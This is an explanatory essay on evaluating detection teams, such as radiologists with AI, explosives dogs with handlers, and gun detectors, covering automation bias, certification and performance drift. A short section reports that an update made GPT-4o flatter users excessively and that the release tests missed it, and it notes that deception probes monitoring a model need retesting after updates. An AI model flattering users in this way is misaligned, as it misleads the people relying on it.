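In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues use the term automation bias for people's tendency to favor the suggestions of automated systems. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* measured this bias in nine people who read 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced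 readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, so other very experienced readers might not be as resistant.

A detector can also mislead people by failing to flag a target. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at these cases. A reviewer who sees every image can catch targets the detector misses, but may be less likely to do so than if the detector weren't running.

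For a team whose reviewer sees everything, the detection rate is

D × a + (1 − D) × b

where *D* is the detector's own detection rate, *a* is the share of detected targets that the reviewer calls, and *b* is the share of missed targets that the reviewer finds anyway. If *D* is 90% and *a* is 98%, the team detects 95% of targets when *b* is 71% and 92% when *b* is 39%.

A test with 100 targets would include only about ten that this detector misses, too few to measure *b* well. The examiner can add more missed targets, but then has to report the results for detected and missed targets separately and combine them with the formula. With 50 of each, a team with *b* at 39% would find about 68% of all the targets, below its real rate of 92%. The examiner also has to spread the missed targets among many ordinary images. Otherwise reviewers may notice how often the detector fails and trust it less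 than they would at work.

Average scores can hide the harm from a detector's errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI advice raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong. For students, accuracy rose 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell 9.6 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, students would benefit on average from any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. A hospital that saw only the average gain wouldn't know that the advice had also caused some misdiagnoses.

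Telling reviewers about the danger may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians even though they had been trained in how such systems work. Collecting the human judgment first may be safer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This gave better results than conventional reading.

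But independence isn't always best. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of 52 studies of health-care teams. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician or the AI handed the work to the other. An agency choosing between such procedures should test them with its own staff.

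### Alerts that people ignore and targets they rarely see

Reviewers can also trust a detector too little. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Huegli, 2021) describes the cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue, in a simulated X-ray task where 122 airport security screeners worked with explosives detectors of varying reliability. When the false-alert rate was 20% and the predictive value was 30%, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were difficult to see. If the detector found 90% of those targets, the team would find only about 45%, plus any that the screeners noticed without an alarm.

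A predictive value of 30% is high compared with many real searches. The explosives team that barely met the American standard had a predictive value of 8.3% when 1% of searches contained a target. If screeners lose confidence at 30%, they might well ignore more alarms at 8.3%. The study recommends giving people clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever the predictive value is below 50%. One such instruction, to open every bag that sets off an alarm, would limit the cry-wolf effect, but screeners would also have to open many harmless bags.

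Even without a detector, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Someone who has looked through hundreds of harmless bags may stop searching each one sooner, or want stronger evidence before calling something a weapon. So a test in which half the images contain guns is likely to overstate how well the same reviewers will do at work. If the careful reviewer in the first table confirmed 95% of true alerts in such a test but only 80% on an ordinary school day, the team's detection rate with the same network would fall from 90% to 76%.

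Testing at a realistic prevalence takes a long time. If one vehicle in 100 contained explosives and each search took two minutes, a dog team would need almost 97 hours to encounter 29 targets. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each image would need about four hours to see 29 guns at a prevalence of 1%, but about 400 hours at one in 10,000. Agencies can avoid some of this testing time by placing test items during real work, so the team meets them among ordinary blanks.

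### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial MASAI tested people and a detector together during routine breast-cancer screening, where targets really are rare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

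In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This number was the trial's closest estimate of how many cancers screening missed. The table combines the final results with the detection figures that Sánchez gives from an earlier report on the trial.

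| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alert rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and counted 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that the AI procedure would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, which the upper limit of 1.18 just satisfies. The trial is good evidence that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure, but doesn't establish that the procedure is better.

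The higher detection rate has firmer statistical support but is harder to interpret. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. The two kinds of cancer total 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.76 without, although randomly chosen groups should have had about the same number. Chance may account for some of the gap. The rest would be cancers that radiologists in the AI group found but that standard reading would not have brought to light within two years. Finding some of these early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor the detection of harmless cancers.

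In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, unlike the reviewer who sees only alerts. *Performance across different versions* tested what appears to be the same version of the software on past mammograms, and 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found scored 10. If radiologists had read only the mammograms with that score, they would have missed the other 12.9%. MASAI therefore doesn't support leaving low-scoring mammograms unread.

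The trial also changed both the number of radiologists and the marks on the image at once, so its results can't show how much each change contributed. And because no group relied on the AI alone, the results can't show whether the radiologists and AI together did better than the AI would have done by itself.

### Experiments that also tested the AI alone

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that did include this comparison. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If two groups average 75 and 70 points and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5.

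People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so many of these losses probably occurred when someone overruled a correct AI or accepted a wrong one.

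The result is less settled than the average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23. Most of the experiments also used AI systems that are now several years old.

In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Because the study excluded simple classifiers, it provides only indirect evidence about people who read alerts from a gun detector or a deception probe.

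In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people generally make a good AI worse. They reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people 30 tasks in one session, without letting them practice or telling them which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each task.

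When people received explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (0.30), although the 95% credible interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues stress that these comparisons are between different studies, none of which varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Still, it makes sense that people need to see an AI fail before they can learn when to distrust it.

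If they are right, many experiments have tested beginners and underestimated what an experienced team can do. An examiner should therefore give reviewers the same practice and feedback before the test as they get at work. The highlighting on the image in a school gun alert is a kind of explanation, so a reviewer who never finds out what the student was holding is in much the same position as the people who got explanations without feedback.

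### The three arms of a team test

A complete test of a team has three arms: the person alone, the detector alone, and the two together. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the detector helps, and comparing it with the detector alone shows whether the person improves on the detector's results.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Together and person alone | Does the detector help the people who now do the work? |
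| Together and detector alone | Does the reviewer improve on the detector's own calls? |
| Person alone and detector alone | Which should do the work if only one can? |
| Together and the present procedure | Should the agency switch, as Swedish clinics considered doing? |

A seller might report only that people using the detector do better than people working alone, which can be true even when the people are making the detector's results worse. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% on written cases and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital that saw only the physicians' scores might conclude that the model had little to offer, instead of asking why the physicians gained so little from it. Even so, one trial with written cases is a poor basis for letting the model diagnose patients alone.

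All three arms should use the same items, or items the examiner has divided at random. A reviewer who sees the same image twice may remember it, so the examiner can split the images into two sets. Half the reviewers then read the first set with the detector and the second without it, while the others do the reverse. The examiner also needs to test more than a few reviewers.

Results from the person-alone arm can go out of date as people get used to the detector. In one study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the fall. But an examiner who tests only people who have relied on a detector for a year might credit the detector with making up for a loss of skill that it helped cause.

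Comparing the team with the better of the other two arms can also make the team look worse than it is, because the better score is partly luck. Suppose the person, the detector and the team all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score by about four points. The higher of the two separate scores will average about 72%, so the team will seem slightly worse than its better member although it is equally good. An examiner can avoid this by using one set of items to identify the better member and another to compare that member with the team.

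Dog teams need a different version of the arms, since a handler can't smell explosives. An examiner can ask handlers to walk through the search area without their dogs and guess where the targets are. If they guess better than chance, the hiding places are too obvious, and the team may have found some targets without the dog's help. To test the dog alone, the examiner can keep the handler out of its sight during the search and have someone else record its trained responses on video. A dog that finds 95% of targets that way and 70% with its handler beside it is probably ready for work, and training should focus on the handler. If the dog finds 60% alone and 90% with its handler in a double-blind test, the handler is helping, perhaps by leading it to places it would have skipped, and another handler might not do the same.

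## Whether periodic certification is enough

Many agencies test a detection team about once a year and rely on the result until the next test. This works if the test is similar enough to the team's actual work to predict how well the team will do it, and if the team stays about as good between tests. Recent trials of explosives dogs give reasons to doubt both assumptions, and each has proved false for some AI detectors.

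### How 54 explosives teams did on Standard 092

In the field trial by Karpinsky and colleagues, the same teams carried out the searches in Standard 092 and also searched staged "real-world scenarios," such as a line of people with bags, a pile of luggage and the inside of a vehicle. In one scenario, the target was in a pressure cooker in someone's baggage.

Of the 56 teams, 54 completed at least one full day. None met the standard's pass mark of 90% detection. The best team found 88% and gave false alerts on 6% of the blanks and distractors. Seven others found more than 70%. Twenty-one teams found between 36% and 50%, and 15 found 35% or less.

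FIU News reported that the dogs had an average success rate of 80%, but the nearest figure in the paper is 79%, the average for the eight best teams. All the teams together found about 47% of the targets in the standard's searches.

Many of these teams probably held certificates. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026) describes all 54 as certified. They are unlikely to have been certified under Standard 092, because Sucher and colleagues found that only 14% of the handlers they surveyed had certified a dog under it, while 74% had a certificate from a national body. Karpinsky and colleagues note that some other bodies use smaller search areas, leave out the odor recognition test, or let the evaluator decide what the requirements mean. A team can evidently pass one certification test and fall far short on another, and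 its actual work may differ from both tests.

### Differences between sites, explosives and days

The table shows the results at the three sites, leaving out the odor recognition tests.

| Site | Detection, Standard 092 | Detection, scenarios | False alerts, Standard 092 | False alerts, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest (office building) | 38% | 45% | 6% | 7% |
| Southeast (university) | 72% | 65% | 13% | 15% |
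| West (prison) | 42% | 30% | 9% | 13% |

The Southeastern teams found the most explosives but also gave the most false alerts. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that these teams may have been readier to call an alert, but that probably explains only part of the difference. A common statistical model of the trade-off between finds and false alerts assumes that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for blanks and another for targets. Under this model, if the Southwestern teams had called alerts readily enough to reach a 13% false-alert rate, they would have found about 55% of the targets, well short of the Southeastern teams' 72%.

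Heat doesn't explain the pattern well either. The Karpinsky trial's outdoor searches took place at 90–96°F in the Southwest but at 57–69°F in the West, where the teams did about as badly. The Southeastern test was easier in at least one respect, because the boxes in its parcel search had no tape on them.

Results also varied among the six explosives, which the researchers identified only by number for security. Teams found Explosive 2 in 87%, 74% and 64% of trials at the three sites, and did worst on Explosive 6 at every site. Four of the six are expensive or difficult to obtain, so some teams may have had little practice with them. An overall detection rate is a poor guide for an agency that expects one particular explosive.

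The changes between the two days were even larger. Detection of Explosive 5 rose from 8% to 50% in the Southwest and from 25% to 74% in the Southeast. Karpinsky and colleagues take such gains as a sign that exposure to an explosive improves later detection. But detection of Explosive 2 fell from 92% to 35% in the West.

Some of this variation probably came from the test itself. Outside the recognition tests, Explosive 5 was in a parcel on the first day and a room on the second, while Explosive 2 was in a room on the first day and a parcel on the second. If parcels are harder to search than rooms, detection of Explosive 5 would seem to improve and detection of Explosive 2 to decline, even if the dogs hadn't changed. A certificate that depends on where the examiner happened to put each explosive is a poor basis for predicting how a dog will perform over a year of work.

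False alerts followed a more consistent pattern. In the scenarios, teams gave false alerts on 14% of distractors and 8% of blanks. The items that often drew false alerts included marker pens, anti-static bags, latex gloves and the alcohol wipes used to clean surfaces between samples. The researchers had weighed the explosives into anti-static bags while preparing the trial, so a dog that had learned to detect the bags could have given some correct alerts because of them, as well as false ones.

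### Boxes with tape on them

Explosive 4 was in a parcel on both days, so it allows a fairer comparison. In the Southwest, where the researchers had taped the boxes shut and filled them with packing material and office supplies, teams found it 5% of the time on the first day and 67% on the second. In the Southeast, where the flaps were only folded and the boxes had no packing, the figures were 70% and 100%.

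The 5% on the first day was one team out of 20. Only 12 teams did the search on the second day, and eight of them found the explosive. Even if all the missing teams would have failed, the rate would have risen from 5% to 40%. The teams had apparently learned something by the second day, perhaps because the evaluators told them after each call whether it was right. Many handlers said they didn't normally train or certify with closed boxes, yet a mailed bomb is likely to be in a sealed box.

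Bunker and colleagues describe what dogs seem to learn from open boxes. Some punched the top of the box with their noses, which opens a folded box and releases the odor but does not open a taped one. Others ran their noses quickly along the top and moved on, although odor escapes from a sealed box mainly at its seams and corners. Some gave up on the boxes and searched the furniture, which had probably led to rewards more often in training.

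Bunker and colleagues tested 13 certified teams in Texas and Florida in 2026 to see whether a little training would help. Each team searched ten taped boxes, one containing C4, one containing TNT, and eight containing distractors. The dogs then took an easier odor recognition test and had less than 30 minutes of training, which included extra practice with TNT. Handlers first rewarded the dogs for sniffing at holes in the corners of a box, and the holes became smaller and fewer as the dogs progressed. Finally, the teams searched ten taped boxes again.

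| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 found | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| TNT found | 2 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All targets found | 7 of 26 (27%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| False alerts on the other boxes | 5 of 104 (5%) | 14 of 104 (13%) |

Eight teams improved, five stayed the same and none got worse. If improvement and decline were equally likely, all eight changes would go in the same direction 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸).

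The teams became better at finding explosives as well as readier to call them. They made nine extra finds and nine extra false alerts; if they had chosen the extra boxes at random, that many false alerts would have come with only about two extra finds. Without a control group, the experiment can't show how much of this change came from the training and how much from searching the same kind of boxes twice. The researchers also used 50 grams of each explosive, less than half the minimum that Standard 092 normally requires, so the low scores don't show how the teams would have done in a standard parcel search.

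All 13 dogs recognized C4 in the easier test, including eight that had just missed it in a taped box. Those eight evidently had trouble with the box, not the odor. But single trials can mislead. Both teams that had found TNT in a parcel missed it in the recognition test that followed.

### Whether the standard predicts performance at work

Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that performance on Standard 092 may predict how well a team does operationally. The publisher's news item, *Sniffer dogs tested in real-world scenarios reveal need for wider access* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the correlation between the Standard 092 and operational tests validates the standard.

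Teams that did better on the standard's searches also tended to do better in the scenarios. The eight best teams on the searches averaged 79% on them and 86% in the scenarios. The 21 teams that scored between 36% and 50% on the searches averaged 43% and 38%, and the 15 weakest averaged 25% and 29%. If the best teams had merely been lucky on the searches, their scenario scores should have fallen toward everyone else's, but they were higher.

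Two teams did badly on the standard's searches but found 80% and 100% of the targets in the scenarios. Their results are weak evidence against the connection, because the scenarios contained only five targets. A team with a true detection rate of 45% would find at least four of the five 13% of the time, so we might expect two or three of the 21 middling teams to do so by luck.

It is less clear what the connection means for work outside the trial. Both kinds of test used the same dogs, handlers and explosives on the same two days. In both, the evaluators knew where the targets were, so a handler who unconsciously picked up their cues could have scored well twice. Nervousness or an unfamiliar building could likewise have lowered both scores. And each scenario was a short search by people who knew they were in a trial, whereas bomb dogs at work may go months without a target. Average scores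 also don't always carry over, since teams in the West found significantly fewer targets in the scenarios than in the standard's searches.

The trial also couldn't show how a certified team would perform, because no team reached the pass mark. It supports using Standard 092 to rank teams and find their weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that a team scoring 90% will find even close to 90% of bombs.

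Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that if dogs can't find an explosive in the test, they won't detect it in real life. The parcel results suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, because many teams found on the second day what almost all had missed on the first. But a team that encounters its first taped parcel at an airport won't have had an earlier attempt to learn from.

### How a dog's performance can decline

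A dog that knew an odor when tested may not know it as well six months later. Bunker and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel in which dogs got better at finding TNT when they encountered it often, then got worse when TNT became rarer in training.

Many working dogs seem to be in the second position. Karpinsky and colleagues report that some teams may encounter certain explosives only once or twice a year, when they travel to take a certification test. The test is then most of their practice with those explosives, and its result shows them at their best. This could help explain why 11 of the 13 certified dogs that Bunker and colleagues tested failed to recognize TNT. Another possible reason is that TNT gives off little vapor, whereas manufacturers add a strong-smelling chemical to C4. Bunker and colleagues didn't record how often each dog had trained with TNT.

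The samples can change too. DeGreeff told FIU News that training samples kept in the same place take on a "storage scent." Dogs then learn to look for that scent and may miss fresh explosives. An agency that tests its dogs with the same stored samples won't notice the problem, because the dogs will keep passing.

Standard 092 calls for at least 16 hours of training a month, but one handler complained to Sucher and colleagues that nobody requires certified teams to train. Another said staff shortages had left him so little time that he could count "on two hands" the times he had been able to run his dog. In their survey, 90% of handlers reported more than four hours of training a week. That is reassuring, but the handlers volunteered for the survey, and those who train least may not have answered. Hours are also a crude measure, because a dog that spends all 16 on smokeless powder gets no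 practice with TNT.

Long stretches of work without a target may also wear dogs down. Texas Tech University's *Learning and Tools* recommends gradually adding blank areas to training so that dogs learn to keep searching when they find nothing. NPSA, a British government security agency, publishes guidance on keeping dogs' performance in operational searches as high as in training. A ten-minute test with two targets in ten boxes can't show how well a dog searches after hundreds of empty cars.

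None of this evidence gives a rate of decline, and Bunker and colleagues didn't retest their dogs weeks later to see whether the improvement lasted. An agency has to measure how quickly its own dogs lose a skill, and it can't do that with one test a year.

### The Epic sepsis alert

A neural network's results can get worse even when its settings stay fixed, because the people, objects or equipment around it change. Engineers call this drift, a word that also covers changes in the detector itself or in the people who read its alerts.

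Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 that involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the researchers studied, it produced an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

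Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. Moving the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alerts while increasing the other, but it couldn't have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The company revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it.

This was a failure of resemblance, since the earlier tests hadn't predicted how the model would do in Michigan. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a failure closer to drift. A second study led by Wong, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), found that the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The model hadn't changed, but the hospitals had postponed routine operations and filled up with patients whose new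 disease had many of the signs of sepsis, so a test in January 2020 would not have shown how well the model worked in April. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but nurses suddenly had far more of them to check. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off for a time.

Smaller changes could affect a gun detector in the same way. A school might replace its cameras, repaint a corridor or adopt a new uniform. Low winter sun might also cast shadows that weren't in any test image.

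### Software updates

A vendor can replace a detector's neural network overnight, whereas a detection dog changes gradually. The new version may have the same name but detect different guns from the old one.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested two versions of the language model GPT-4, three months apart, on whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so neither was much good at telling the difference. The drop reflected a real and drastic change in how the model tended to answer, rather than in its mathematical ability. The test had no blanks (samples without the target), which here would have been numbers that aren't prime. Anyone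 who retests a detector after an update also needs blanks, to tell a change in its ability to detect from a change in how readily it raises alerts.

For a deception probe, an update to the model it monitors matters as much as an update to the probe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, but that none of the tests it used to approve the release had measured flattery. An unchanged probe trained on the earlier version would have been reading activations from a model that behaved differently. Its old test results might still have held, but OpenAI would have had to test it again to find out.

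### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Suppose a dog team takes a test once a year and passes if it finds at least nine of ten targets. Midway between two tests, its true detection rate falls from 90% to 70% and stays there. At the next test, it still has about a 15% chance of passing (0.149), so the test catches the decline after six months 85% of the time. Otherwise, the team works for another year before it has to take the test again, when it again has a 15% chance of passing. The average delay is

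6 + 12 × 0.149 / (1 − 0.149) ≈ 8.1 months

A longer test wouldn't help much. Even if a yearly test never passed a bad team, a decline that began midway between tests would go undetected for six months.

Suppose an examiner instead hides two targets a week in the places where the team works or trains, without telling the handler when or where. The agency reviews the results every ten weeks and sends the team for retraining if it missed five or more of the 20 targets. A team that still finds 90% of targets has a 4% chance of missing that many, while a team that has fallen to 70% has a 76% chance.

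If the decline begins halfway through a ten-week period, the first review covers ten targets from before it and ten from after. The agency then has a 37% chance of noticing after five weeks, and a 76% chance at each later review:

5 + 0.63 × 10 / 0.76 ≈ 13 weeks

| | Yearly test, 9 of 10 to pass | Two hidden targets a week, reviewed every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets a year | 10 | 104 |
| Chance that a team still at 90% fails at least once in a year | 26% | 20% |
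| Average time to notice a fall to 70% | 8 months | 3 months |

The weekly method is quicker and slightly less likely to fail a good team. It can also show gradual changes that a pass or fail result would hide. If a team misses one target in the first ten weeks of the year, two in the next ten and four in the ten after that, it has passed every review but is probably getting worse.

Hiding 104 targets a year takes considerable work. Someone has to place them, keep the handler from knowing about them, and make sure that an alert in a railway station doesn't cause an evacuation. If each target takes an hour of the examiner's time, each team would require about two and a half working weeks of that time a year. The agency can also hide only the materials it has, so a team with no access to TNT still wouldn't learn whether its dog could find it.

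### Threat images and covert tests

Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, for the people who read baggage X-rays. Software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who presses the alarm button learns that the threat was artificial, and the software records who missed it. Once the library of pictures exists, each additional trial costs almost nothing, so an airport can collect hundreds of results for each screener during ordinary work.

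The inserted pictures also make threats less rare, which may help screeners stay alert. The airport then has to keep using them, because the results come from screeners who see a threat every so often, and the same screeners might do worse without the pictures. Screeners may also learn to recognize the pictures if the library is small or the pictures don't quite match the bags around them. The method can't test whether the person who opens the bag would find the bomb.

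Placing a picture of a gun in the review queue of an AI detector tests only the reviewers, because the network never processes the picture. To test both, the vendor would have to feed test footage into the network and have a reliable way to stop a confirmed test image before it reached the police. At Kenwood High School, a prompt cancellation didn't prevent the police response. A school shouldn't run such tests until it has fixed that problem.

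Unlike an announced test, a covert test shows how the whole system performs when nobody expects a test, including the parts that software can't check. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew the screening procedures well, so they may have been harder to catch than most smugglers, but that can hardly be the whole explanation for a detection rate of 4%.

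A covert test doesn't show which part of the system failed. A weapon might get through because the machine missed it, because a screener cleared the image, or because someone searched the wrong bag. Covert tests are also too expensive to repeat often, and 70 attempts spread over several airports can't show how well any one airport is doing. In schools, the tests are also dangerous, because an actor carrying a hidden replica gun could get shot.

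### Field logs

Field logs are the cheapest alternative, since agencies already have reasons to keep them. According to AAFS, Standard 092 sets minimum requirements for records of a team's deployments as well as its training and certification. Agencies can detect a change from a log without planting hidden targets. If a dog has alerted to 2% of cars for years and then alerts to 8% for a month, the dog, the handler or the traffic has probably changed. The sepsis model's sudden rise from 9% to 21% was visible in the alert counts before anyone had checked a diagnosis.

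With a network, engineers can also record every score, including those too low to produce an alert, and compare this month's scores with those from the month of the test. They can track simple image properties, such as brightness and sharpness, which might reveal that a camera has slipped and is filming the ceiling.

Most logs don't show missed targets. A dog that has stopped looking for explosives gives fewer false alerts, so its log may seem to improve, as the tiger-dropping dogs' false-alert rate did with an unfamiliar handler. If students began carrying a type of gun that a network had never learned to recognize, its scores and alert counts might hardly change. Logs are useful for deciding when to retest, but they can't replace testing.

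### Retesting after a change

An agency can also make a certificate expire as soon as something important changes. For a dog, that could be a new handler, a long illness or a new supplier of training samples. For an AI detector, it could be a new software version, threshold or camera. For a probe, any update to the monitored model should count.

Retesting a network is relatively easy because the agency can run the same stored images through the old and new versions. It should compare every call, not only the detection rates. If each version finds 90 of 100 guns but the new one misses a different ten, the update has created ten new misses that the overall rate doesn't reveal. Reviewers who had learned what the old version tended to overlook would now look in the wrong places. The agency should also replace some images from time to time, since a vendor that knows them may tune its network to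 pass.

If a vendor updates its software every week, however, a full test at several schools each time would be impractical, and requiring one could discourage the vendor from fixing known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a compromise for medical devices that use AI. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

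A plan for an X-ray detector might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version, tested on a fixed set of images, finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one and gives no more false alerts. The manufacturer would have to keep the old version if the new one failed. A school could put similar terms in its contract with the maker of a gun detector.

Writing the plan takes work, and the manufacturer has to predict which changes it will want. The manufacturer also usually runs the tests itself, so the FDA relies on it to follow the plan and report honestly. The larger weakness is that both methods depend on someone knowing that a change has occurred. The change during the pandemic did not follow an update, and a dog can begin to forget the smell of TNT without anything alerting its handler.

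### Why agencies should keep the periodic test

The yearly test is still worth keeping even if weekly hidden targets reveal a decline sooner, mainly because without it the agency would be evaluating its own work. Its examiner would know the handlers, use the same samples and favor the same hiding places. Over a few years, the dogs could learn those habits while their results stayed excellent.

An outside examiner can bring explosives that the agency can't store, test the dog in a building it has never entered, and apply the same pass mark to every team. These conditions exposed the problem with taped boxes. Several handlers told Sucher and colleagues that the trial had revealed weaknesses their own training had missed, and one said he would rather make mistakes in the trial than "out there."

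The full Standard 092 test is hard to arrange, though. Karpinsky and colleagues needed two days, from about 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m., and would have saved little time by leaving out the scenarios. At one site they had to combine rooms to make them large enough. Smaller agencies may not have access to a suitable building, and most of them could not repeat the whole test every few months.

One handler said the US Department of Defense combines the two approaches. Its teams take what he called a "basic run of the mill certification," followed every six months by more realistic exercises. An agency with less money could have an outside examiner visit once or twice a year with explosives the agency can't obtain, and use its own samples for hidden targets in the weeks between.

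## What a certificate establishes about the detector

A gun detector's certificate may support only a much weaker claim than that the detector recognizes guns, though a school principal may assume it means that. The table lists five claims that people infer from a pass, starting with the one that requires the least evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|
| The detector passed this test | A record of the test and the result |
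| Its error rate on such cases lies within a stated bound | Enough independent trials on cases from a described group |
| It will perform about as well in use | Evidence that the work resembles the test and that nothing important has changed since |
| It responds to the target and not to a shortcut | Matched pairs, or other experiments that separate the two |
| People understand its inner workings | An account of how it produces alerts, accurate enough to predict them on new inputs |

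Suppose a dog passes a double-blind test by finding all 29 targets. If the trials were independent, the examiner has shown with 95% confidence that the dog detects more than 90% of such targets. The result doesn't show how the dog will perform after months of searching cars that contain no explosives. If every target came in the same kind of bag, it also doesn't show that the dog was smelling the explosive rather than the bag. Nobody can explain the inner workings that lead any dog to alert.

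A buyer may not need all five. A detector that relies on a shortcut can work well as long as the shortcut keeps appearing with the target, and police used dogs long before anyone knew much about how dogs detect odors. But a buyer who needs a detector to work well in use, and has evidence only that it passed a test, is taking a risk that the certificate doesn't show. American courts take a similar risk when they accept a drug dog's alert because of the dog's test results.

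### Aldo's two alerts

On June 24, 2006, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Liberty County, Florida, because its license plate had expired. Harris was shaking, had an open can of beer and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked his dog around it. Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine and four other drugs, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of those drugs, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid and iodine crystals, all used for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked it at home.

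While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again over a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, and this time the search turned up nothing of interest. Wheetley thought Harris had probably left the odor of methamphetamine on the handle.

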